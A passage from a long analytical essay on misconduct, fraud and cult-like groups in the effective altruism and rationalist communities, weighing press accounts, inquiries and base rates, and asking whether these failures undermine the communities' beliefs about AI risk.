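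Many of the women asked for anonymity because a small number of people and organisations control the best jobs in EA. The man a woman complained about might live in her house, know her next employer and date her friends. When Gopalakrishnan described her experiences on the EA Forum in November 2022, one commenter wrote that her post would "pollute the epistemic environment", and she took it down.

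TIME's most detailed case is about a house in San Francisco where roughly a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman who had dated the house's male co-leader told its female co-leader that he had committed sexual misconduct against her. The female co-leader said he had also once climbed into her bed without her consent, and she recommended that he step down. Both women say the other residents then turned against the female co-leader. The man denied both allegations and said she was using them to control him. Police confirmed only that both women had filed reports.

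The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One of them estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that the chance of living with an offender was between 27 and 96 per cent. The arithmetic is right for about 31 housemates, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is 27 per cent and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 96 per cent. But the residents had to decide about one man whom two women had accused, and the chance that at least one housemate has committed sexual assault is hardly relevant to that. Suppose that 5 per cent of men have committed sexual assault, and that an accusation like the first woman's is 20 times more likely if the man is guilty than if he is innocent. Her accusation alone would then raise the chance that he was guilty from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent.

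A resident brought in a mediator, who worked in tech and had no formal role. The female co-leader recalled the mediator immediately saying that the worst possible outcome would be destroying the man's career, and that nobody should ever go to the police. The mediator told TIME that she believed the women and that others had misrepresented her words. She said she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise people. A neutral mediator is hard to find in a group where everyone knows everyone. In another dispute, she was dating the accused man when she spoke to both sides and recommended a way forward, though she did not regard this as an official mediation.

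Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. The total of about 140 is hard to interpret. EA has no list of members, so nobody knows how many people could have complained, and women who feared for their careers may not have reported misconduct. Wise also pointed out that some of the accused had only attended an event years before.

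### Owen Cotton-Barratt's apology and the inquiry

Owen Cotton-Barratt soon identified himself as the man in the story about the job interview. He resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' British arm on 11 February 2023 and then apologised publicly. He said the episode was more than five years old and that he and the woman had been friends who spoke openly about sex. He had suggested her as a candidate but had no part in the employer's decision. He also regretted four other occasions when he had told someone he was attracted to them.

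In an early draft of his apology, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he and the woman had discussed their mutual attraction. When he checked the draft with her, he learned that this had not been her experience at all. She had felt pressure to match his tone because he was older and better connected. He had expected anyone who was uncomfortable to tell him.

Effective Ventures hired a law firm to lead an inquiry and published its boards' conclusions in early 2024. *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* reports that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, which upset several of them. Some of this happened after Wise had told him that such behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop. He said this finding confused him. The boards banned him from their activities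 for two years from his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct. He accepted the restrictions and called the overall picture broadly accurate.

The findings about the complaints system matter more for judging the community. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's and did not hand the case to a colleague. She had told two board members some of what she knew, but not in their role as board members, and she alerted the full boards only after TIME's article appeared. The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased her, and judged her team's mistakes unintentional. In the discussion under Effective Ventures' *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation*, a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated Cotton-Barratt without the TIME article. Wise said she hoped she would eventually have seen there was more to do, but that she might not have.

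So a magazine had to start a process that EA's own institutions could have started in 2021, when a report about him reached Wise. That supports the critics' complaint that EA is insular. The published inquiry counts somewhat in the institutions' favour, because it criticised their own staff as well as a man who had already left.

### Misconduct as "minor" beside an AI apocalypse

Ellen Huet's Bloomberg investigation followed in March 2023. She interviewed eight women, and five women told her that men in the community had sexually assaulted them or committed other misconduct. Gopalakrishnan, Joseph and Rochelle Shen, who had run a group house, appear in both articles, so adding Huet's eight women to TIME's seven would count some people twice.

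Huet also reported that people cited AI safety concerns when two women raised sexual misconduct. One woman, who works in AI, had heard stories of misconduct by male leaders and asked her peers about them. They treated the behaviour as a minor character flaw that hardly mattered compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. Another woman said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. After she confronted him, she lost job offers and speaking invitations, and people told her that allegations like hers were holding back AI safety.

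The direct evidence for the connection is these two women's memory of what their peers said. The peers are unnamed and their remarks undated, so outsiders cannot ask them what they meant. The accounts are believable, particularly because both women describe much the same excuse, but they do not show how common the excuse was.

Other evidence is better documented but less specific to AI. When CFAR's panel considered the earlier complaints about Brent Dill, it wrote that he "should be seen as an ally" and praised his "heroic responsibility". The panel was weighing his usefulness to a cause while judging his conduct, but the cause was CFAR's work in general, and the panel did not mention extinction. Qiaochu Yuan, who left a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley after he became convinced that AI might wipe out humanity within 20 years, told Huet that people will do almost anything if they think it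 will help prevent the end of the world. He was describing how someone could exploit that belief, not a case of misconduct he had seen someone excuse.

The excuse also fails by its own standard. Ignoring an assault doesn't necessarily make human extinction less likely, even if someone sincerely thinks the assault is a small thing by comparison. If a respected researcher drives two others out of the field, fewer people are left to work on the problem. The woman whose peers dismissed the stories later moved to Canada, where she still works on AI.

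Fear of AI probably gave some people a reason to overlook misconduct, but it seems less likely to have been the main reason. In the San Francisco house, people worried about one man's career, and nobody is reported to have mentioned AI. People who value a colleague can nearly always find some larger purpose that a complaint would damage. Belief in an AI apocalypse can provide such a purpose whether it is true or false.

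### Doubts about the press accounts

Some members of the community thought both articles were misleading. A writer who had herself been the target of false rumours guessed that, if she had witnessed the incidents TIME reported, she would have found the accused blameless in about 80 per cent of them. She reasoned that any visible and controversial group will have a few members who describe others unfairly, and that a reporter looking for bad stories will find those people. Her warning about selection is fair, but the figure was a gut feeling and she had not investigated the cases.

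A more concrete objection is that the articles left out context. The Centre for Effective Altruism reviewed TIME's cases and said that one of the men resembled a longtime critic of EA whom it had banned from its events almost five years earlier. It had also decided not to admit the male co-leader of the San Francisco house. TIME's readers could not have known this, and might have assumed that both men were still welcome. Critics of Bloomberg's article complained that it gave few dates, which made old incidents seem current. But the Centre did not recognise two of TIME's other cases, which suggests that its complaints system was missing some cases.

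The cases that outsiders can identify may also be the ones that the community handled best, so judging the anonymous cases by them is risky. A woman is more willing to be named, or to give details about a man, if the community has already taken her side, because she has less to lose than a woman whose friends abandoned her.

Defenders of TIME's article argued that its claims about the structure of EA hold even if some of the anecdotes do not. A 2020 survey found that more than 70 per cent of EA's members were male. Men controlled most of the funding, and colleagues often lived together or dated. Few people disputed any of this. These facts make misconduct easier to commit and harder to report, but they do not show that it was common. *EA sexual harassment* calls for evidence that the rate is higher in EA than elsewhere, which is a separate question.

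Cotton-Barratt's case is a useful test of the sceptics' guess because it is the anecdote in TIME that an outside inquiry examined. He added context that softened the story, saying, for example, that he was employed as a researcher at the time and only later began connecting people with jobs. But he confirmed the central facts, and the inquiry found a longer pattern than TIME had reported. One case cannot show that the other anecdotes are accurate, but it makes the 80 per cent guess look too high.

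### The Nonlinear dispute

Kat Woods, her partner Emerson Spartz, and his brother Drew founded Nonlinear. The founders and some of their staff lived together and travelled from country to country. Nonlinear ran an incubator for new projects and received $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2022. The fund also supported Lightcone, where Ben Pace managed an office for people working on AI risk and related causes. When Woods and Drew Spartz asked to visit that office in early 2023, people warned Pace about how Nonlinear had treated former employees.

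Pace spent the next six months investigating. *Sharing information about Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) relies mainly on the accounts of two women, called Alice and Chloe, who each worked for Nonlinear for several months between late 2021 and July 2022. They described very low pay and near-total dependence on their employers for housing, travel and company. They said the founders had advised them not to spend time with "low value people", including their own families. Chloe said she drove without a licence almost daily for a month or two, with the founders' encouragement. Both said they feared retaliation if they spoke. According to Pace, who quotes the email, Woods once pressed Alice for a quick decision by writing that people were busy saving the world and "we can't let our issues hold them back". This is a milder form of the excuse that Huet reported.

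He published the post on 7 September 2023. Afterwards he paid each woman $5,000 of his own money, which he disclosed in the post. Nonlinear soon said it disputed 85 of his claims. It published its full reply on 12 December, with a roughly 200-page appendix containing messages, contracts and other records. The table compares some of the main claims with the replies.

| Subject | Former employees' account, as Pace reported it | Nonlinear's reply | What is still in dispute |
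|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 a month, when Chloe had expected a package worth about $75,000 a year | A written contract promised $1,000 a month plus living costs, a package worth about $70,000 | Whether free travel and housing are a fair substitute for pay |
| Isolation | They could not live apart from the founders | Alice lived elsewhere for part of her employment, and Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two months | How dependent the women were on the founders, since the absolute claim seems wrong |
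| Food during illness | Nobody would fetch vegan food for Alice | The founders fetched food while ill themselves and had vegan food in the house | What exactly Alice received |
| Drugs | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | Woods asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy | Whether the request covered anything else |
| Retaliation | Woods threatened Alice's career | Woods warned that, if Alice's attacks continued, she would tell her own side, which would end Alice's career | Whether this was a threat or self-defence |

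The last row is the most revealing because the two sides largely agree about what happened. Nonlinear argued that anyone being slandered may warn the slanderer before replying. That is reasonable if Alice's stories were false. But an employer with friends and funders throughout a small field can end a career much more easily than a former employee can. The warning would also frighten an honest complainant as much as a dishonest one.

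Nonlinear also published claims about Alice's mental health and said that she had accused at least 28 other people of abuse. A record of false accusations would be relevant, but Nonlinear removed the details, so readers cannot tell how many of those accusations were false. Even if Alice was mentally ill, the founders could still have treated her badly. Attributing the complaints to mental illness or a habit of false accusations also works less well for Chloe, because Woods had told Pace that Chloe was "fine". Future complainants will have noticed that a former employer published such claims about someone who complained.

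Nonlinear stressed that only two of its 21 employees had complained, which makes the complaints look exceptional. But according to Pace, those two were the only employees who worked with the founders in person. A remote intern's good experience is weak evidence about what it was like to live with the founders.

The most thorough criticism of Pace's methods came from an outsider who first heard of the affair that December. In *Effective Aspersions*, TracingWoodgrains (2023) pointed out that Lightcone's staff spent close to 1,000 hours on the investigation but only three on a call to put the allegations to the founders, about 60 hours before publication. The founders asked for a week to gather evidence, but Pace and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused. On the last day, Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing member of the community, read a draft and warned that it contained errors. Pace corrected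 some. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the claim. By then, Nonlinear had threatened to sue.

TracingWoodgrains and Habryka then wrote a neutral description of the situation, which TracingWoodgrains put to several journalists, three of whom replied. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* said she would be wary of promising sources a date at all. Jesse Singal thought it depended on whether the accused could quickly produce evidence. Herzog and Singal employed TracingWoodgrains, so the panel was not independent, but none of the three knew which case they were judging.

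Pace had told readers that he had searched for negative information. He advised them to imagine the worst credible material he could have found about an organisation, and to change their minds only so far as the real material was better or worse than that. This is sensible advice about selection, but it doesn't correct errors, and readers who followed it would still have been misled about the food. Pace hurried because his sources were afraid and he had promised them a publication date. But after six months, waiting another week would have done little harm compared with publishing false claims about named people.

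Pace's main conclusion is better supported than some of his details. It is fairly safe to say that two young employees were very unhappy in a job with almost no boundary between work and home, and that they were afraid to say so. How far the founders were to blame is still disputed, and the documents probably can't settle it, because only five people were present for much of what matters.

### Complaints in a small network

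The Nonlinear affair shows that a small network can be dangerous for the accused as well as the accuser. Alice and Chloe feared that the founders could ruin their prospects. But according to *Effective Aspersions*, the women's complaints had spread privately for months before anyone investigated them, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences. The women had asked the Centre not to tell Nonlinear what they had said. In a larger profession, one organisation's private suspicion would matter less, because there would be other conferences and employers.

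Dependence also makes silence hard to interpret. Cotton-Barratt took a woman's friendliness as agreement when she felt unable to object. An influential person in such a network will hear fewer complaints than people have, and so may believe that nothing is wrong. People may also avoid telling their funders that they disagree with them about AI, although none of these cases involved such a disagreement.

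More money and staff did not prevent a serious failure at the Centre itself. In February 2026 an employee wrote in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026) that after she was raped outside work, a colleague circulated a document containing a sexualised description of the rape and speculation about her mental health. At least 11 people received it. Two independent legal reviews followed, and then a settlement. By her account, an investigator found that managers had not taken the reasonable steps to prevent harassment that British law requires, but had not knowingly ignored it. The Centre's leadership apologised to her. This case is better established than most of the 2023 allegations. It does not depend on anyone's opinion about AI, and managers at an ordinary charity could have made the same mistakes.

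She and two colleagues, who work in AI safety and the wider EA world, began collecting confidential reports of harassment and discrimination that October. Lorenz (2026) writes in *Discrimination in AI safety* that they have heard many first-hand accounts of weak or missing complaints systems. They plan to ask Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and other funders to require minimum standards from the organisations they support. The concentration of funding makes complaining risky, but it also means that a rule adopted by a few funders would reach a large share of the field's nonprofits, though not AI companies, which do not need grants.

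## Whether such failures are more common here than elsewhere

A list of scandals can't show whether they are more common in these communities than elsewhere, because it doesn't count the people among whom they happened. Six assaults in a year would be alarming in a village but remarkably few in a large city. A critic who thinks something is specially wrong with these communities needs to know how many members they had, over how many years, and how often similar people elsewhere are involved in such scandals.

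### Who counts, and for how long

The best estimates of the community's size come from surveys that its members run. EA's survey researchers checked groups whose size they roughly knew, such as EA Forum users and regulars at local meetings, and found that about 40 per cent of each had answered the 2019 survey. The survey had 926 highly engaged respondents, which at that rate implies about 2,315 such people in all. The researchers had to guess how many less involved people had not responded, and estimated the active membership at about 6,500, with a range of 4,700 to 10,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025.

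Rationalists are harder to count. LessWrong's community survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023, and the community can't have changed size that fast. Looser definitions give larger numbers. *ACX Survey Results 2024* covers 5,981 readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, and the EA Forum had 13,700 logged-in users in the year to September 2023, though only 4,500 in a typical month. If only AI safety work counts, the number is much smaller. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people work on it full-time. Adding the two movements together also counts many people twice, since 28 per cent of LessWrong's 2023 respondents called themselves effective altruists and another 35 per cent said "sorta". Ten thousand is a reasonable round figure for both movements combined, but 5,000 and 20,000 are defensible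 too.

Most of these people have little contact with one another. In 2023, 12 per cent of respondents said that meeting other members was part of their everyday life "all the time", and another 15 per cent said "sometimes". High-demand groups recruit mainly from people who live and work together, so a critic could fairly calculate the rate of failures among this much smaller group. The critic would then have to compare them with other people who live that way, such as those in religious communities or co-operative houses.

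The communities also grew. If membership rose steadily from zero to 10,000 over 15 years, it averaged 5,000, and using the final size to calculate the rate of scandals would give half the true rate.

Age and sex also matter. In EA's 2024 survey, 69 per cent of respondents were men and the median age was 31, and young men commit more violence than other people. Someone asking whether the community's ideas or habits cause harm should therefore compare it with other groups of young men. For a woman deciding whether to go to the community's parties, the unadjusted rate is the relevant one.

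### Harassment

The most direct attempt at a comparison is *EA sexual harassment*, which Nathan Young posted in May 2026. CEA's community health team reported 19 cases of interpersonal harm for 2021, in line with the 20 or so complaints a year that TIME reported. Young judged that between three and six of the 19 clearly involved sexual misconduct, which he divided by 4,700 to 10,000 members to get a rate of 0.03 to 0.13 per cent a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT publish figures from the offices that handle complaints under Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education. Those offices receive reports at a rate of about 0.6 to 2 per cent a year and open formal investigations at about 0.09 to 0.17 per cent.

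These figures are weak evidence that EA is safer than a leading university, because the number of reports depends on both how often misconduct happens and how often people report it. If 1 per cent of members suffer misconduct in a year and a tenth of them report it, the office records a rate of 0.1 per cent. It records the same rate if 2 per cent suffer misconduct and a twentieth of them report it. Young gives an example that counts against his own comparison. Durham University made it easier to report sexual assault, and for the next few years it ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported assaults.

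The replies to his post show how large the gap could be. One commenter had received unwanted flirtation at more than half of about ten EA conferences and, as far as they could recall, at none of about 20 other professional conferences. They had reported none of it, partly because they could not tell whether workplace rules or party rules applied. Another commenter, who works in Washington, said it was normal there for drunk older men to grope people at work events, and that the organisers of an AI policy event linked to EA had responded far better than the commenter would have expected in industry. Underreporting happens everywhere, and it would cancel out of the comparison if it were equally common everywhere, but nobody has shown that it is.

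Surveys avoid this problem because they also reach people who never complained. Young cites a 2024 workplace survey in which 35 per cent of women said they had experienced sexual harassment during their careers, and converts this to roughly 1 to 5 per cent a year. The conversion depends heavily on career length. If the risk is constant, 35 per cent over ten years is about 4 per cent a year, and over 30 years about 1.4 per cent. For technology he relies on a 2017 survey of women who contribute to open-source software, which also asked about lifetime experience. Neither survey can be compared with a count of complaints to one office, and Young offers no better figure for technology firms.

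He gives figures from only one survey that asked women inside and outside EA the same questions, a survey of readers of Alexander's earlier blog. Among women in EA, 18 per cent said someone had sexually harassed them at work, compared with 20 per cent of the other women. For harassment outside work, the figures were 57 and 61 per cent. The survey shows no excess among women in EA, but the answers cover whole lifetimes, including the years before the women joined EA, and the other women read the same blog. A better survey would ask women in EA, economics departments and start-ups identical questions about the past 12 months. CEA carried out about 40 interviews and analysed survey data on women's experiences in 2023, but Young could find no published results.

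An event organiser who replied in *EA sexual harassment* thought it didn't matter much whether harassment is more common in this community than elsewhere, because a community that wants to reduce suffering should try to make its events safe regardless. That is right for someone who runs events, but a critic who treats harassment as a sign of something peculiar to this community needs a comparison with other communities, and none exists yet.

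### Fraud

Researchers have measured corporate fraud more carefully. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much of it goes undetected. The share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share committing it multiplied by the chance of detection, so dividing the share caught by that chance gives the total share. To estimate the chance of detection, they used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large US public companies had been Andersen's clients. These companies suddenly needed new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for similar fraud.

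After Andersen collapsed, misconduct that had begun earlier came to light about three times as often at its former clients as at other companies. This implies that ordinary scrutiny exposes at most about one fraud in three, since even the extra scrutiny of those clients may have missed some. Dyck and colleagues concluded that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 14 per cent. They use "fraud" loosely. The cases behind the estimate ended in settlements, so no court established intent, and many involved misleading shareholders rather than taking anyone's money.

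Suppose a movement depends on three very rich donors, each running a company with a 10 per cent chance of such misconduct in a given year. The chance that at least one of the companies is engaged in it that year is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. A movement that takes money from a few business fortunes should therefore expect some of it to come from companies engaged in misconduct. This makes FTX only slightly less surprising, because stealing billions of dollars from customers is much rarer than misleading shareholders. FTX was also a private company based offshore, unlike the firms in the study.

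No usable figure exists for how often a charitable movement's largest donor turns out to be a thief. EA's own record does not provide one either, because a single event is statistically compatible with underlying rates that differ by a factor of more than 200.

### High-demand groups

There is no usable comparison figure for coercive groups, in the Bay Area or in other ideological movements. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. *CULT COUNTRY*, an article in the magazine *Reason*, describes one approach that looks for an authoritarian internal culture whether or not the group is religious, so pyramid schemes, psychotherapy groups and would-be revolutionary parties can count. A list of new religious movements would leave out Leverage and Black Lotus as well as their equivalents elsewhere, so a critic who counts those two against the rationalists can't use it for the comparison.

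It is also easy to count a group as a failure just because its beliefs sound odd. In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. analysed ratings from people who had used an online questionnaire with 15 criteria. Among current and former members of the groups, the best single predictor of calling a group a cult was that it discouraged members from seeking outside information. Unusual predictions about the future were the weakest predictor, and had no significant effect once the other answers were taken into account. The respondents chose to take a test about cults, so they are not a typical sample. Still, their answers suggest that a sensible count would include groups that isolate and control people, regardless of their forecasts about AI. Leverage and Black Lotus would probably qualify.

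The Bay Area has produced such groups for decades, including three that had nothing to do with AI. The Peoples Temple had its headquarters in San Francisco before more than 900 people died at its Guyana settlement in 1978. The Symbionese Liberation Army, a small revolutionary group formed in the East Bay, murdered Oakland's schools superintendent in 1973. The Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist organisation in San Francisco, controlled much of its members' working and private lives until the mid-1980s. Brennan adds that several Bay Area groups outside rationalism, such as Esalen and Circling, have become absorbed in the workings of the mind and in how members relate to one another.

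If such failures are unusually common in the Bay Area, rationalists will look worse when compared with the whole United States than when compared with their neighbours. But these examples can't give us a rate either, because nobody knows how many people belonged to the area's radical left in the 1970s, or how many small groups failed in similar ways without becoming famous.

### Six groups in 15 years

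An example with assumed numbers shows how much the missing rate matters. Suppose a community of 10,000 members has had six harmful groups in 15 years. If comparable populations produce one such group per 10,000 people per decade, the expected number is 1.5. If groups appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly *k* of them is e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!, where λ is the expected number. The chance of six or more is one minus the sum of the chances of zero to five, which is about 0.4 per cent. At that rate, six groups would be very strong evidence that something unusual was going on.

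If comparable populations instead produce three groups per 10,000 people per decade, the expected number is 4.5, and six or more would occur about 30 per cent of the time, which is not unusual. Both rates are guesses, and someone who has spent time around communes or revolutionary parties might find a rate of three more believable than a rate of one.

The count of six is also doubtful. Brennan writes of "perhaps half a dozen" rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, but adds that some seem to have done no harm beyond holding bad opinions. The groups known to have hurt people are Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians. The table shows the results for three groups instead of six, and for other community sizes.

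| Average membership | Assumed rate elsewhere (per 10,000 people per decade) | Expected groups in 15 years | Chance of six or more | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 2.25 | 3% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 4.5 | 30% | 83% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 3 | 9 | 88% | 99% |

With three harmful groups, only the first row gives a chance below 5 per cent. A critic who calls the record abnormal therefore has to argue that the community is small and the rate elsewhere is low, or find more harmful groups than the three people usually name.

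The calculation also assumes that one group's appearance doesn't make another more likely, which is probably false here. The groups drew on the same few thousand people in the same city, and some people knew members of more than one. Clusters are more common when events are linked this way, so the small percentages in the table are too low.

Choosing the community after hearing about its scandals can also make an ordinary community look unusual. Suppose there are 100 subcultures of 10,000 people, all with the lower rate. The chance that a particular one produces six or more harmful groups is 0.4 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 36 per cent. Someone looking for the subculture with the worst record would therefore find one with six or more quite often, even if all 100 were alike. This objection has some force against writers who came across rationalists through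 the Zizians, but less against those who were already studying rationalists because of their influence on AI.

Few towns of 10,000 people have had three groups like these in 15 years, so such groups are probably more common in this community than among the general public. It is much less clear whether they are more common than among other idealistic young people who move to the Bay Area and live in group houses. Critics who want to blame the community's ideas need this second comparison.

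### Strange cases and hidden ones

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder are not unusual, but people would rather read about a murder with an elaborate philosophical justification. A tenant who kills a landlord over the rent may get a paragraph in a local paper, while a similar case gets worldwide coverage when the suspects are vegans with a theory of decision-making and a samurai sword.

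Homicide is a useful check because the police record nearly all of it. The United States has about five homicides a year for every 100,000 people, so 10,000 average Americans would commit seven or eight in 15 years. Prosecutors attribute four killings to people linked to the Zizians. That isn't high by national standards, but it probably is for a population made up largely of graduates and programmers, who kill much less often than average, although all four cases are connected with one small group. Nobody has searched for ordinary killings by other community members, so the count may be incomplete.

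Selection also causes some failures to be undercounted, because people in a small network are often afraid to complain. Brennan left some groups unnamed to protect privacy. Ordinary misconduct is easy to hide in a closed community, and it lacks the strange details that attract reporters. So the public record probably overstates how bizarre the community's failures are and leaves out many of the ordinary ones.

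On the other hand, people in this community write about themselves at great length. Curzi, Taylor and Pace all published detailed accusations on their own initiative, and hundreds of readers argued over them in public. Badly run churches and restaurants seldom leave such a record. It is hard to say whether secrecy or publicity has the larger effect, and the balance may well differ between harassment, which is easy to hide, and the public breakup of a group.

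### Affinity fraud

Affinity fraud spreads through a group whose members already trust one another. The fraudster belongs to the group or pretends to. A few respected members invest early, receive the promised returns and recommend the scheme in good faith. Others take the recommendation as a sign that somebody has checked the accounts, though each may be relying on someone who did not check either. When doubts arise, members often prefer to settle them privately, which gives the fraudster more time.

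The Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, a Pennsylvania organisation run by the evangelical businessman John Bennett, is the closest parallel to EA's experience because its victims were charities. Bennett told Christian colleges and missions that anonymous benefactors would double any money they left with him for a few months. There were no benefactors, and he paid the early depositors with later deposits. Colleges that had received their doubled money praised him to others. The scheme collapsed in 1995 with losses of more than $100 million. Albert Meyer, who taught accounting at one of the colleges, had worked out what was happening and warned the college, but it went on depositing money.

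The Baptist Foundation of Arizona sold investments to churchgoers and told them the profits would support Baptist causes. Its managers hid losses on property by selling it at inflated prices to companies their associates controlled. The foundation, which Arthur Andersen audited, owed about 11,000 investors more than $500 million when it failed in 1999.

This kind of fraud can also spread among colleagues who do not share a religion. Kenneth McLeod, a Florida financial adviser, gave retirement seminars to federal employees and sold many of them shares in a bond fund that did not exist. He took at least $34 million from about 260 people before the scheme collapsed in 2010. Many of them were law enforcement officers, including agents of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, and they trusted him because their colleagues did.

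FTX fits this pattern only in part. Alameda's first money came from effective altruists, but most of the people Bankman-Fried stole from were customers who had never heard of the movement. The professional investors who missed the fraud had no such tie to him, so the deception did not require a close-knit community.

These cases are almost no evidence about whether a group's beliefs are true. A fraudster needs people to trust one another, and they can do that whether they are right or wrong about God, crime or AI. Bennett's fraud did not make Christianity less likely to be true. McLeod's victims were linked more by occupation than by doctrine, and the collapse of his scheme did not make their knowledge of drug smuggling less reliable.

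The cases do show how people can mistake a recommendation for an investigation. Meyer belonged to that world as much as the people who ignored him did, but he had looked at the accounts.

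## Whether the failures and the risk beliefs have a common cause

A fraud counts against a group's beliefs only if whatever let the fraud spread also sustains the beliefs. For example, a shipping company might lose its payroll because one clerk signs every form without reading it. Passengers should worry if the same clerk signs the ships' safety certificates, but if an engineer inspects the ships instead, the loss is not evidence about their safety.

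The scandals bear on AI risk in this way only if some habit or arrangement helped cause them, it also affects what people believe about AI, and people would believe something noticeably different without it. The last condition can fail even when the habit explains why people hold a belief. A student may accept evolution only because a teacher vouches for it, but would also accept it after studying the evidence. Even if all three conditions hold, they show only that the beliefs are less informative, since people who trust one another too readily can settle on an estimate that is too low as easily as one that is too high.

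The most likely common causes are deference, concentrated funding, social penalties for dissent, and distrust of outside experts. All four could explain why concern rises towards the centre of the network. In February 2026, organisers of a gathering for leaders in existential-risk work asked 59 of them to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent, while AI researchers in general give figures nearer to 5 or 10 per cent. But worried people are also more likely to join, and people who study a danger closely may understand it better. The difference in estimates doesn't show which explanation is right, so each proposed cause needs more specific evidence.

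### Deference

Deference helped Bankman-Fried, because many people trusted him on the word of leaders they admired. If deference also sustains the AI risk beliefs, members' risk estimates should be close to those of prominent figures, and many members should struggle to explain the reasoning behind their own estimates.

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Vox, January 2023), Carla Zoe Cremer, then a student at Oxford, wrote that inexperienced effective altruists often defer to high-ranking ones. Some do so out of "epistemic modesty", giving weight to people who seem better informed, and others because a question might reveal that they had not understood the argument. Each assumes that the movement's best minds have worked through the details.

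*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous essay of more than 20,000 words by about ten members, appeared the same month. Most of the contributors worked on existential risk, and they had written most of the essay before FTX collapsed, so it is not just hindsight. They describe how people come to treat an opinion as settled. A prominent member with little training in some field writes a quick blog post about it, the post enters reading lists and introductory courses, and newcomers conclude that somebody has dealt with the question, though often the post's author never meant it to be authoritative. This kind of deference doesn't require a domineering leader, which makes it harder to notice.

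The estimates do not look like simple copying. The 59 leaders' answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent. People repeating one authority's figure would have agreed more closely. The leaders could still have taken the framing from others, including the assumption that it makes sense to put a number on the risk, and then chosen their own number. One researcher objected that the poll was close to circular, because the organisers had invited people partly for sharing an outlook and had circulated memos by some of its best-known advocates. An organiser replied that readers' votes had determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

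Forecasts whose outcomes are already known offer a better check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for five tests of AI research ability were mostly close to the actual scores. Whatever they had absorbed from one another had not spoiled their judgement of the next year's progress. But nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether a capable system would seek power.

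When Griffes (2023) linked to Cremer's article on the EA Forum, in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied with a defence of deference. He argued that learning things takes time and money, so it is rational to ignore most information, and he thought this excused the typical recipient of an FTX grant. Griffes answered that the movement's whole premise is that it can work things out better than established institutions.

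Kulveit's argument is a better defence of the community's beliefs about AI than of its trust in FTX. If people took finance on trust because they were busy studying AI, their mistake about finance is poor evidence about their work on AI. Cremer says they also defer to others about AI, which would defeat this defence, but her evidence is what she saw and what people told her. Her claim seems most plausible for newcomers and least plausible for specialists like Carlsmith who publish their reasoning step by step.

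### Money from a few donors

Bankman-Fried's wealth gave leaders a reason to give him the benefit of the doubt when people complained about him. To test whether money has a similar effect on beliefs about AI risk, researchers could compare the risk estimates of people who depend on EA donors with those of otherwise similar people who don't, or compare the same people's estimates before and after they receive a grant. There seems to be no published study of either kind, so the evidence is mostly testimony about pressure.

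Cremer's own experience is the best-known example. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote "Democratising Risk", which argued that much of the method in existential-risk research made no sense, and that a handful of people should not decide for everyone which risks are worth taking. Some effective altruists urged them not to publish, because donors might withdraw and the institutes where the two worked might close. Another member later told Cremer that about ten people controlled nearly all the movement's resources.

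*Doing EA Better* accepts that the main grantmakers sincerely welcome disagreement, but still holds that someone whose rent depends on the next grant will drop any project that could look disloyal. This self-censorship can happen without a hostile funder, and it is hard to measure because nobody records the applications that people decide not to write.

Some evidence directly about AI points the other way. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed no sign that financial markets expected transformative AI soon. The other went to a criticism of an analogy with evolution that supports many predictions of disaster. A second prize went to an essay arguing that deceptive AI is less than 1 per cent likely by default. A funder that wanted only agreement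 would not have chosen these essays. But a single prize doesn't provide a steady income, and few researchers could build a career on arguing that their funder's main cause is mistaken.

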